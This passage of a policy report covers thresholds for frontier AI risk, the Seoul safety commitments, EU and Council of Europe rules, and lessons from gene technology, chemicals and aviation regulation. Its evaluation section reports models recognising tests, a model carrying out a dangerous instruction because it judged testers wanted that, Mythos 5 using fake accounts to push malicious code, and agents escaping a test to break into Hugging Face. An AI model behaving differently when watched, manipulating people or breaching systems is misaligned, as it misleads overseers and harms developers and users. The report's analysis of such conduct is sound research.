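Two further METR publications in November show how these problems affect thresholds. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. So a company and an evaluator with extensive access to its data can disagree about whether a model has crossed the company's own threshold, and other countries would find it hard to settle such a dispute. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could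 help other developers move faster.

Assessors who have to decide before a model's release don't have evidence from its use afterwards, which can affect how confident they are. In March, METR (2026) judged the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 very low but not negligible, and said it would have been less confident if people had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

### Models that notice the test

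METR's March review also warned that the model might have behaved well partly because it recognised the tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models can do this. Twelve models were shown records of conversations and computer tasks, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which came from tests. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model did best. The study shows that models can recognise tests when asked to, but not how often they think about it unprompted or act on it.

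The evidence on whether models act on a suspicion that they are being tested is mixed. In *SayDo* (2026), which covers models that control robots in a simulation, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash behaved unsafely in 24% of the hazardous tasks in which it suspected a test and in 39% of the others. However, suspicion did not seem to affect results systematically. In one case the model reasoned that refusing might be the correct behaviour in a test, decided that the testers probably wanted it to continue, and carried out the dangerous instruction. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites studies in which researchers changed a model's behaviour by strengthening or weakening its awareness of being tested, and another study that found small effects at most.

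A model's awareness that it is being tested could distort results in either direction. The model might behave well because it expects someone to be watching, or badly because it thinks its actions in a simulation have no consequences. In a test of ability, it might deliberately do poorly.

Experts can disagree about how to interpret the same test results. In an evaluation by Britain's institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether better training caused the improvement or the models noticed they were being tested. The cause matters for setting a threshold because only an improvement from better training would carry over to real use.

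*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) argues that assessors should narrow their claims when they know that a model behaves differently under test. For example, they could report that a model refused to sabotage its task in a setting it could recognise as a test, but not that it refuses in general. This is good advice, but a government that has to approve or block a release needs to know how the model behaves in general.

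### Alternatives to a risk threshold

Given these problems, governments might skip the risk calculation and agree only on capability thresholds, as most companies have done. Nobody would then have to reveal an estimate of attacks.

But then nobody could say how much risk the threshold permits or why it was set there. A threshold without a stated reason is also easy to change. Anthropic's August report lists, among the changes since its previous report, new versions of its thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. The new versions may well be better, but an outsider would need an agreed level of risk to judge whether they are stricter or more lenient in the ways that matter.

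Others would prefer red lines, meaning behaviours that governments prohibit outright, such as a model copying itself without permission or helping someone build a biological weapon. Amodei's proposal to the Security Council for a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons would set a red line of this sort. Red lines are easy to explain, and they suit governments that refuse to weigh deaths against economic benefits.

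Proving that a model will always follow the rule is difficult. If it passes 3,000 independent tests without a violation, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that it violates the rule less than about once in 1,000 cases. At a million similar requests a day, that would still allow up to about 1,000 violations a day, and the calculation assumes that the model behaves in real use as it does in tests. Governments could punish violations after they happen, but to prevent them, they would have to decide what rate of violations is low enough, so they would still need a risk threshold.

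Structured safety arguments, often called safety cases, require the developer to claim that a model is safe enough for a particular use, divide this claim into smaller ones and give evidence for each. For example, the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report has eight main claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that the company has considered the right threats. The claim that the models have no unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment rests on four others, about earlier models, deliberately flawed training experiments, the training of the current models and the results of tests. A reader who doubts the final conclusion can find the step that seems weakest. Developers can also add new kinds of evidence to a safety case without governments having to renegotiate a threshold.

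Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects that the science of loss of control is too immature for this. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a system would try to escape human control, and companies' claims are too imprecise for an outsider to verify or disprove. For example, Anthropic's phrase "somewhat unlikely" could describe a probability thousands of times higher than 1 in 10,000. Cotra wants outside investigators to produce much more evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can judge it and eventually agree on standards. More published evidence would be useful under any of the approaches, but companies want to keep their research secret.

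Governments could combine these approaches by agreeing on a capability threshold, requiring a safety case for any model that reaches it, and keeping red lines for a few acts that none of them would permit under any circumstances. The capability threshold would probably be the easiest part to agree on. Accepting another country's judgement of a safety case would require far more trust, particularly if the developer had redacted the most important evidence.

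## Are the promises kept, and where are they backed by law?

Most of the companies that made safety commitments in Seoul have published a safety policy, which is the commitment that is easiest to check. The policies are vague about the hardest one, stopping work on a model that is too dangerous, and Anthropic has since dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. Binding law exists mainly in the European Union, whose AI Act has applied to frontier developers since August 2025, though the Commission could not enforce it against them until August 2026. A Council of Europe treaty would also require states to assess AI risks, but too few have ratified it for it to take effect.

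### What the companies promised in Seoul

Sixteen developers made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, including Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Samsung and the Chinese company Zhipu. More had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The text, which the policy database AGORA reproduces in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight numbered commitments. The first four describe how a company should decide whether to go ahead with a model:

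1. Assess the model's risks before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
2. Set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, explain how the company chose them, and give examples.
3. Explain which safeguards will keep the risk within the thresholds.
4. Set out what the company will do if a model reaches a threshold. In the extreme, this means "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

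The other four concern better methods, clear responsibilities inside the company, public reporting, and the role of outsiders. The companies were to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025, showing how they had done all this.

The company judges for itself whether a model has reached a threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient. It should seek input on the thresholds from "trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate", but nobody else has to agree that the remaining risk is low enough.

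The companies also wrote that their approaches "may evolve in the future" and that they would publish any changes and their reasons. Some flexibility is sensible because the science is young, but a company could also loosen a threshold shortly before a release and plausibly argue that it had kept its word.

### How the companies score

The best evidence on the frameworks is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 study by the safety group SaferAI. Ten months after the deadline, twelve companies had published frameworks, so at least four of the original sixteen signatories had not. SaferAI scored each framework against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%.

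For each area, the table compares the median score with the score a company would get if it adopted the best practice found among the twelve companies on each criterion.

| Area | Median score | Score with the best existing practices |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and comparing them with a limit | 17% | 39% |

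Overall, such a company would score 54%, three times the median. Scores are low partly because companies lack governance practices that others already use. For example, seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit. In risk analysis, even the best practices would earn only 39%, which suggests that scores are also low because some of the methods don't exist yet.

Several of the weaknesses concern central parts of the Seoul pledge. The companies had agreed that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but many thresholds depend on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition. No company scored above 25% on defining how much risk it tolerates. Most used phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as pausing development, which is a much weaker promise than committing not to develop the model. They also often left unclear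 who makes the final decision.

The scores measure what companies have written down, which the researchers acknowledge may differ from what the companies do. A developer might test its models carefully despite having a thin document, or ignore an excellent one. The scores also involve judgement, and the criteria follow a risk management framework that SaferAI's own researchers had proposed. A score of 18% therefore means that a company's framework contains little of what SaferAI looks for, not that the company kept 18% of its promises.

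An earlier study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), scored 16 companies on a different pledge, which they had joined between July 2023 and July 2024 and which is unrelated to the White House accord of 2026. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum all scored at least 66%. The other ten scored 60% or less, with an average of 40.7%. The researchers thought the gap arose because the pledge better fitted the business practices of the first companies to sign. They doubted that these companies' extra time to publish documents explained it, since nearly all 16 had had more than 15 months. The forum also publishes technical reports partly to help companies comply, and its members are large enough to employ people to write the documents that researchers score.

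Finding out whether companies keep their promises requires someone to examine their internal practices. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) describes three ways to do this. A reviewer can grade the commitments as written, turn them into specific controls, or rate how mature the company's processes are. The first is simple, but a vague commitment leaves much room for interpretation. Controls are easier to check, and auditors already use them in finance. For instance, a promise to protect a model's files could become a rule that only named employees may copy them and that someone reviews the access log every week. An auditor can then ask for the log. However, the controls would usually be written by the company or a firm it hires, either of which could choose easy ones.

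Four major developers agreed at the Bletchley summit to let outsiders test their models before release. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, Politico reported in late April 2024 that three of them had yet to give Britain's institute the agreed access. That was less than six months after the summit, so it shows a slow start but not necessarily a broken promise.

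### When a company changes its promise

SaferAI found that some frameworks had become weaker over time without a clear justification. Companies often don't publish a list of changes, so outsiders have trouble telling whether a revision reflects new evidence or lower standards.

The most prominent case came after that study, in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, as The Next Web recalled in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026). Anthropic argued that a pause by one developer would not make the world safer if less careful competitors carried on. The argument is serious because a developer that stops alone loses its influence over the technology while the danger remains. But it applies to every developer, so if all of them accept it, none will stop. The Seoul promise not to develop a model above the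 threshold has no exception for what competitors do.

Whether the change broke the Seoul pledge is debatable, because the pledge allows companies to revise their approaches if they explain why. But a high compliance score guarantees little about what a company will do later. Anthropic had the best score of the twelve, and within about two months it had removed one of the commitments that set it apart.

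### Do governments keep their promises?

Researchers have been scoring governments for longer. The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto picks some of the commitments from each summit and gives every member +1 for full or nearly full compliance, 0 for partial compliance and −1 for failure. For example, if five of eight members got +1, two got 0 and one got −1, the average would be +0.5, or 75% on a scale from 0 to 100%.

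Such scores show whether governments took relevant action after making a promise, and they let readers compare countries and subjects. They can't show that the promise caused the action, because governments often promise what they already plan to do. They also don't measure how much a promise was worth. A government could reasonably get full marks for the Seoul ministers' plan on thresholds just by sending an official to a workshop, while one that promised to pass a law and got it halfway through parliament would score lower despite doing far more. High scores for weak texts are therefore poor evidence that declarations work.

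### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies directly in all 27 member states, and to foreign companies that offer their models there. It places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. A model presumptively belongs to this group if it exceeds the compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Under Article 55, the developer must:

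- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks

These duties are general, so in July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice drafted by independent experts. Its chapter on safety and security is much like the Seoul pledge but adds details the pledge left out. It covers four risks: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. A developer that follows it writes a safety framework, decides in advance what level of each risk is acceptable, and goes ahead only if the model's risks stay within those levels. It sends the AI Office the framework and a report on each model. It also lets independent evaluators test the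 model, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find anyone qualified. The deadlines for reporting serious incidents range from two days, if critical infrastructure has been disrupted, to fifteen.

The code still lets each developer choose its own limit, so it doesn't provide the common threshold that the Seoul ministers wanted. The main difference is that a public authority receives the developer's reasoning and can object to it.

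By August 2025 the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Signing is voluntary, but the law applies to everyone, so a company that doesn't sign has to show that it complies in another way. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that more than 180 organisations have joined a separate code on labelling AI-generated content. That long list can make it seem that more companies accepted the safety chapter than actually did.

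#### Enforcement so far

The Commission could not enforce the duties during the first year they applied. It gained that power on 2 August 2026. As 高 explains, the AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate a model and obtain access to it, order a company to fix problems or withdraw the model, and impose fines. According to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, it can also evaluate a model before release. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

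The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August and asked developers of systemic-risk models additional questions about Article 55. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that supervision had been very cooperative until then. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a scientific adviser to support model testing.

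*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their recent safety incidents. It wanted to know how many there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. By early December, no publicly known enforcement against frontier developers had gone beyond such questions. Four months is a short time to prepare a case that may end up in court, so the lack of further action is weak evidence about whether fines will follow.

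Capacity is a more serious worry. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began. The office has to supervise several developers, each with new models every few months and four kinds of risk to assess, so it will have to rely heavily on what companies submit.

In an open letter summarised by Uuk, several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell make a related criticism, that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, such as how much compute they used and how their tests turned out. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify these claims. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned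 of it from a company blog post. The reporting duty already existed, but the Commission could not yet punish breaches. The agents had also escaped from a test, which is hard to fit into rules written for products on the market.

The EU doesn't consider its own law sufficient. Its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said that incidents like the one at Hugging Face are often international, and that the EU is pursuing common rules through the G7, the G20 and the UN. The Commission can keep a dangerous model off the European market, but it can't stop a company from training it in California or using it there.

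### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, adopted the first treaty on AI in May 2024 and opened it for signature that September. Several countries outside Europe, including the United States, Japan and Canada, helped negotiate it.

Article 16 requires states to adopt measures for identifying, assessing, preventing and reducing the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. In its commentary on the treaty, the Council of Europe (2024) explains that assessment should begin early, continue throughout a system's life and be properly documented. States must also consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban, but each state decides which uses are incompatible with human rights. The treaty would therefore make risk assessment compulsory without making the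 results comparable between countries.

The exemptions remove much of what matters for severe risks:

- States need not apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security interests.
- Matters of national defence are outside it altogether.
- Research and development is exempt until a system is made available for use, unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.
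- For private companies, a state can either apply the treaty's principles and obligations directly or take "other appropriate measures", which may be voluntary.

The last point matters most for frontier AI, because companies build the models. Norway and the EU have said they will apply the treaty's obligations to companies, the EU through the AI Act. Ukraine chose other measures. A country could therefore join the binding treaty but use only a voluntary code to address the risks from AI companies. The Council of Europe says the duty to address those risks is still binding, and that it expects such countries' approaches to develop over time.

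#### How its assessment method works

The Council of Europe has also produced a method for these assessments, called HUDERIA. It has no legal force, so states can use it, adapt it or ignore it. The *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) divides an assessment into four parts. Suppose, for example, that a city wants to use AI to choose which welfare claims to check for fraud.

The city first analyses what the system is for, whom it affects, and whether its data reflect past discrimination. It can decide at this stage that AI is the wrong solution. It then consults the people concerned, such as claimants and the charities that advise them. Next it assesses how serious, likely and reversible each possible harm is, and how many people it would affect. A wrongly stopped payment is easy to refund, but an eviction that follows from it may not be reversible. Finally, the city plans safeguards, perhaps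 a human check before any payment stops and a quick appeal, and reviews the assessment as circumstances change.

This method suits a system that has a known purpose and affects identifiable people. It is much less suitable for a frontier model, which has thousands of uses and whose worst harms may come from someone unknown to the developer. None of the four steps measures whether a model can help build a weapon. Its attention to reversibility would also be useful in frontier assessments, because the formula for expected damage treats recoverable and irrecoverable losses the same.

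#### Signatures and ratifications

By 23 October 2026, 20 states and the EU had signed the convention, according to Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The signatories include the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026).

The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three by members of the Council of Europe, according to the legal journal eucrim. The EU is not a member, so all three are still missing, and the treaty is not in force more than two years after it opened for signature. The United States signed on the first day, under President Biden, but the current administration's objections to global governance make ratification unlikely.

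Even in force, the treaty would impose few specific requirements. The Council's parliamentary assembly, PACE, observed during the drafting that the text was often very general because it had to accommodate different legal traditions. A legal analysis, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), argues that such generality is useful because the treaty's principles can guide the development of human rights standards. That could help someone challenging a government's use of AI, but it is little help to a regulator deciding whether a new model is safe to release.

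### Do voluntary texts lead to law or delay it?

Yoshua Bengio welcomed the companies' Seoul pledge as a step towards international governance but said it would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures", Tech Monitor reported. Supporters of voluntary texts can point to several cases where such measures followed. The treaty's negotiators took the G7's Hiroshima code into account and drew on the Bletchley Declaration. The EU's code of practice requires a safety framework much like the one companies promised in Seoul. California's SB 53 makes large developers publish their frameworks, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes fines of up to $1 million for violating them. Legislators could require these documents partly because companies had already shown they could write them.

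However, the decision to legislate often came before the voluntary commitments. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, years before the Bletchley summit, and the Council of Europe had begun preparing its treaty even earlier. The voluntary texts influenced the rules on frontier models, but they were not the reason the Act or the treaty was created.

Britain provides some evidence for the opposite claim, that pledges give governments an excuse to wait. In 2024 Computer Weekly asked the technology department when it would push for mandatory commitments, and the department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". A year later the government was still telling parliament that it expected companies to keep their word. But a government reluctant to regulate would probably have found another reason to wait, so the pledges may have made the delay easier without causing it.

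Binding rules also get delayed. The EU has postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027 and in some cases August 2028. The treaty may take even longer. A pledge that companies can adopt quickly is useful in the meantime, if governments treat it as a draft of the law and set a date for replacing it. The Seoul pledge set a deadline for companies to publish their frameworks but none for governments to make them compulsory.

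A law that fines companies for breaking their own frameworks can also encourage them to promise less. A developer that commits to stop at a clear threshold takes on far more legal risk than one that says it "may consider" stopping. The EU's code reduces this problem by specifying what a framework must contain. SB 53 leaves companies more room to choose, and it is still unclear what counts as a violation.

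## What do earlier agreements on gene technology, chemicals and aviation show?

States have agreed on how to assess genetically modified organisms, chemicals and air safety without first agreeing on how much risk is acceptable. Under the Cartagena Protocol, a country can require a risk assessment before it first imports a genetically modified crop for planting. OECD countries must accept each other's chemical safety studies, and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits how well governments oversee aviation safety. The Protocol and the chemicals system have both operated for more than twenty years, even though some of the leading producing countries have not taken part.

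### Gene technology: from Asilomar to the Cartagena Protocol

In July 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences called for a pause in some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The following February, an international group of scientists met at Asilomar, California, to decide whether to resume them. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) acknowledged that scientists might assess the risks differently and that estimates would be "difficult and intuitive at first". The participants still agreed that most experiments could go ahead if the containment matched the estimated risk.

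The participants proposed four levels of containment. For minimal risk, it was enough to wear a laboratory coat, disinfect materials promptly and not eat, drink or smoke in the laboratory. For high risk, a laboratory needed air locks, showers at the exit, treatment of its waste and exhaust air, and host organisms that could grow only in the laboratory. The participants wanted to postpone a few experiments, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. They also expected to revise the levels as they learned more.

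AI companies' if-then commitments similarly require stronger safeguards for more dangerous work. The US National Institutes of Health modelled its guidelines on the Asilomar recommendations, according to the encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference*. People sometimes cite the meeting as proof that scientists can head off a danger early. Katja Grace's study for MIRI, *The Asilomar Conference* (2015), set out to check that account and its lessons for AI. One reason for caution about those lessons is that the new techniques had no practical application in 1975, as Berg and colleagues pointed out, so a laboratory that paused lost time but no sales.

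Rules for laboratories were not enough once companies wanted to sell modified crops, because seeds cross borders and plants reproduce. Members of the UN's Convention on Biological Diversity therefore adopted the Cartagena Protocol, a binding treaty, in January 2000. It entered into force in September 2003, ninety days after the fiftieth ratification, according to the convention's *Parties to the Cartagena Protocol and its Supplementary Protocol*.

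#### Consent before import

The *2000 Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety to the Convention on Biological Diversity* (Centre for International Law, 2000) covers living modified organisms, which are organisms with a new combination of genetic material produced by modern biotechnology. Before the first shipment of such an organism for release into the environment, the exporter or its government must notify the importing country.

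The importing country has 90 days to acknowledge the notice and 270 days to decide, not counting time spent waiting for extra information. It can approve the import, attach conditions or refuse, and it must give reasons unless it approves unconditionally. If it misses the deadline, the exporter cannot treat its silence as consent. The importing country must ensure that a risk assessment is done, but it can require the exporter to carry it out and pay for it. It can also refuse an import to avoid possible harm when the science is uncertain.

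A lighter procedure applies to organisms for food, animal feed or processing, such as a shipload of modified maize for cattle. A country that approves one for its own market must tell the others within 15 days through a shared website, the Biosafety Clearing-House. The others then decide on imports under their own laws.

#### The six steps of a risk assessment

The method is in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Annex III. Risk Assessment*. Suppose a company wants to export seed for a crop that can survive a weedkiller. The assessor would:

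1. Identify new characteristics that could cause harm. The crop might pass its resistance to wild relatives, for example.
2. Evaluate how likely the harm is. This depends partly on whether wild relatives grow near the fields.
3. Evaluate the consequences, such as resistant weeds crowding out native plants.
4. Estimate the overall risk from the likelihood and the consequences.
5. Recommend whether the risk is acceptable or manageable, and how to manage it. Farmers might have to leave a strip of land empty around each field.
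6. Deal with any remaining uncertainty by asking for more information, adding safeguards or monitoring the crop after planting.

Assessors work case by case and compare the risk with that from the unmodified plant. They should not necessarily take a lack of scientific knowledge as evidence that an organism is dangerous or safe.

Annex III does not define "acceptable". Two countries could follow all six steps for the same seed and reach opposite decisions because their wild plants differ or because one tolerates more risk.

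#### Who joined, and what has come of it

The Protocol had 173 parties on 6 July 2026, including the EU, China, India and Brazil, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety Ratification List* (2026). The United States, Canada, Argentina and Australia, all major agricultural exporters, had not joined. They had negotiated with Chile and Uruguay as the "Miami Group", which pushed for lighter rules on food and feed. The group largely got those rules, but Uruguay was the only member that later joined.

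The Protocol still affects exporters in countries outside it. When they sell to a party, the trade must be consistent with the Protocol's objective, and the importing country can apply its own import law. An American seed company may therefore have to supply a risk assessment to Kenya, although the United States has no duties under the Protocol.

By June, 135 parties to the Cartagena Protocol (78%) had submitted their latest national report, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Report of the Compliance Committee under the Cartagena Protocol* (2026). The committee saw only limited progress among countries that had not yet passed biosafety laws. These findings don't show whether the assessments have prevented harm to wildlife, which would be much harder to establish.

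The method has also lagged behind the technology. Lim (2025), in *Discussions on risk assessment of living modified organisms stuck in a loop*, reports that assessment methods were designed largely for crops on land, while developers now also modify fish, algae and microorganisms. At a meeting in October 2025, many countries wanted new voluntary guidance, but a small minority blocked it. Panama opposed any new guidance, and Brazil feared that it would create trade barriers. Lim writes for Third World Network, an advocacy group that favours strict rules, but the dispute would be a serious problem even for people who do not share that view. The parties adopted a decision on risk assessment a year later, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026).

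#### Comparison with frontier AI

The Protocol depends on a border, and frontier AI mostly doesn't cross borders in a way that customs officers could check. A government can keep a model off its market, but people may still reach it over the internet or download a copy. Someone assessing a crop also knows what it is for and where it will grow, whereas a general-purpose model has thousands of uses. And many models would no longer be at the frontier after a 270-day wait.

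The Protocol's fixed baseline is a smaller feature that would carry over well to AI. Under the Protocol, assessors compare a modified organism with the unmodified one. For AI, the baseline could be what people can do without it, which would stop companies from measuring each new model only against the latest one on the market.

The rules let an exporter ask to keep commercial information confidential, but not the summary of the risk assessment or the emergency plans. A similar list of information that nobody may withhold would make the Paris Call's promise to publish "non-sensitive" findings much firmer. However, a summary of a model's weapons capabilities would need more careful editing than one about genetically modified maize.

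The Protocol also requires a country to alert others as soon as it knows of an accidental release that could cross a border and do significant harm. But by June 2026, 25 parties, including Brazil and Saudi Arabia, had not provided details of a contact point for such alerts. Governments want a similar alert system for AI incidents, and it could fail for the same reason.

### Chemicals: one study for many countries

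Governments began to require safety tests for chemicals before they had agreed on how to run the tests. A company selling a new pesticide in ten countries might have to repeat the same animal study for each one. In 1981 OECD members agreed to prevent this through a system called Mutual Acceptance of Data.

The system relies on OECD test guidelines and principles of good laboratory practice. The guidelines describe how to carry out a particular study, such as a test of whether a substance poisons fish. The principles require a written plan, trained staff, working instruments, and records complete enough for someone else to reconstruct the study. If a study meets both sets of requirements, the other countries in the system must accept its data.

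Regulators only have to accept test data from other countries "for assessment purposes", according to a summary of the OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management*. A regulator in Japan cannot demand a new fish study just because the existing one comes from Germany. But it can decide from the German results that the chemical is too dangerous for Japanese rivers, and ban it.

#### Inspections

A regulator that accepts a foreign study has to trust a laboratory it has never seen. Each country therefore has an authority that inspects the country's laboratories and audits some of their completed studies. Inspectors from other countries evaluate that authority. For example, the Japanese regulator relies on German inspectors and has some reason to trust them, because foreign experts have checked how they work.

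Having national authorities inspect laboratories is much cheaper than sending international inspectors to every one. It also leaves a laboratory's confidential records with an authority the laboratory already deals with. A negligent authority could still let bad studies through for years between evaluations, so the system relies on most countries taking inspection seriously.

#### Members and savings

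All 38 OECD members take part in the system, which is also open to other countries that adopt the same test rules and inspections. The OECD lists seven of these as full adherents: Argentina, Brazil, India, Malaysia, Singapore, South Africa and Thailand. China, the world's largest chemicals producer, is not on the list, so the system does not oblige members to accept a study that only Chinese authorities have monitored. A Chinese manufacturer can still sell abroad by ordering its studies from a laboratory in a participating country.

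The OECD put the net saving at around €177 million a year in 2010, and at more than €309 million in *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* (2019). The larger figure covers all of the OECD's work on chemicals, of which data acceptance is a major part. An OECD web page attributes the whole amount to data acceptance, which seems to overstate its share. The OECD is also assessing its own programme, but data acceptance clearly saves money, because about 1,000 new chemicals enter the market every year and a company needs to test each one only once. Avoiding repeat tests also spares laboratory animals.

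The system lowers companies' costs, so they want it to succeed and it does not need much enforcement. Business at OECD's *Chemicals Committee*, which represents industry, cites the same €309 million and offers the OECD its members' technical expertise.

#### Comparison with frontier AI

The closest equivalent for AI would be a rule that governments accept an evaluation from any approved testing body that followed agreed methods. Each government would still decide whether to allow the model. The Network's members have started work on the methods, and their best-practice document resembles an early draft of good laboratory practice, but they have no equivalent of the inspections.

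The science is a serious obstacle to an AI version of this arrangement. A chemical stays the same from one laboratory to the next, and a toxicity test on fish can remain valid for decades. AI test scores can shift with small software differences, as the Network's pilot exercise showed, and the tests soon become too easy. A duty to accept old data could be dangerous if it made a government rely on a test that no longer worked. An AI version would probably need to give each result an expiry date and void it after major changes to the model.

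Avoiding repeat tests would also save less in AI, because developers release far fewer frontier models than the chemical industry releases new substances. More importantly, few governments require any tests. The EU does, but a developer that faces only one mandatory evaluation has no repeat tests to avoid. The chemical industry supported shared data because national laws had already made testing compulsory. AI developers will probably have a commercial reason to join a shared system only after several large markets have passed different testing laws. Governments that want such a system might therefore achieve it faster by legislating separately than by waiting for a common text.

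### Aviation: auditing the supervisors

Governments founded the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), now a UN agency with 193 member states, under a convention they signed in Chicago in 1944. An airliner may fly over several countries on one trip, and all of them need to trust its maintenance and crew. ICAO adopts standards on subjects such as pilots' licences, airworthiness and accident investigation. States write these standards into national law and supervise their own airlines. A state that departs from a standard must tell ICAO, which informs the others.

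For decades ICAO had little means of checking whether governments supervised aviation safety. It created its audit programme in 1999, according to SKYbrary's *ICAO Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme (USOAP)* (2024). Auditors examine governments, not airlines. They check whether a state has put eight critical elements of an oversight system into practice, as ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions about USOAP* explains.

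The auditors ask standard questions in eight areas, including legislation, licensing, aircraft operations and accident investigation. The law firm Deneys explains how the score works:

score = questions answered satisfactorily ÷ questions that apply to the state

If 600 questions apply to a country and it does well on 450, its score is 75%. ICAO's *Safety Audit Results* lets anyone look up a country's score in each area and compare it with the world average.

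#### How states respond to poor results

A state that does badly writes a plan to correct the problems, and ICAO later sends a team to check the evidence. Nigeria scored 70.12% in 2023. A team returned in April 2026 to examine what had changed (allAfrica, *Nigeria*, 2026), and the score rose to 91.45% (Logistafrica, *Nigeria*, 2026). Oman rose from 60.47% and 133rd place in 2020 to 95.95% and fifth place (Oman Observer, *Oman ranked 5th globally for implementing air safety measures*).

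The countries had good reason to publicise these successes. ICAO's *USOAP Report 2022 2024* gives a lower world average of 68.67%, and only 56.05% for accident investigation. The overall average had reached about 70% by January 2026, according to FBC News' *Fiji tops global aviation safety* (2026). Asian Aviation reports that the main weaknesses in 2025 were resolving known problems, employing enough qualified staff and carrying out inspections. These are harder to fix than a missing regulation, so a country's score can rise quickly at first and then stall.

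ICAO cannot fine a state or ground its airlines, and it depends on states to let its auditors in. ICAO told its member states that it postponed ten audit activities during 2022–2024 because states asked it to. Pressure to comply comes mostly from other governments. The United States and the EU can both restrict flights by airlines from countries whose oversight they consider inadequate. After a poor audit, a country's airlines can therefore lose their most valuable routes, and a public ranking embarrasses ministers at home.

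#### Comparison with frontier AI

Auditing governments would be the easiest part of this system to copy. Auditors could check whether a country can legally compel a developer to give access, how many qualified evaluators the country employs, whether companies must report incidents, and who investigates them. They would not need to see a model's files or the results of a weapons test. Even the EU might be marked down because its evaluation unit is small.

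Such an audit would matter most in the United States and China, which have the least interest in submitting to one. For most other countries, it would mainly measure how ready they are to evaluate foreign models, which is still useful to know before relying on their results.

The aviation industry also learns from accidents. A crash is hard to hide, investigators recover the wreckage, and their findings can change how every airline flies. Some AI failures leave a comparable record, such as the logs of the agents that broke into Hugging Face, but the developer holds most of the evidence. Governments should not expect accident investigation to develop by itself for AI if it is the weak point even in aviation, where everyone accepts that crashes need explaining.

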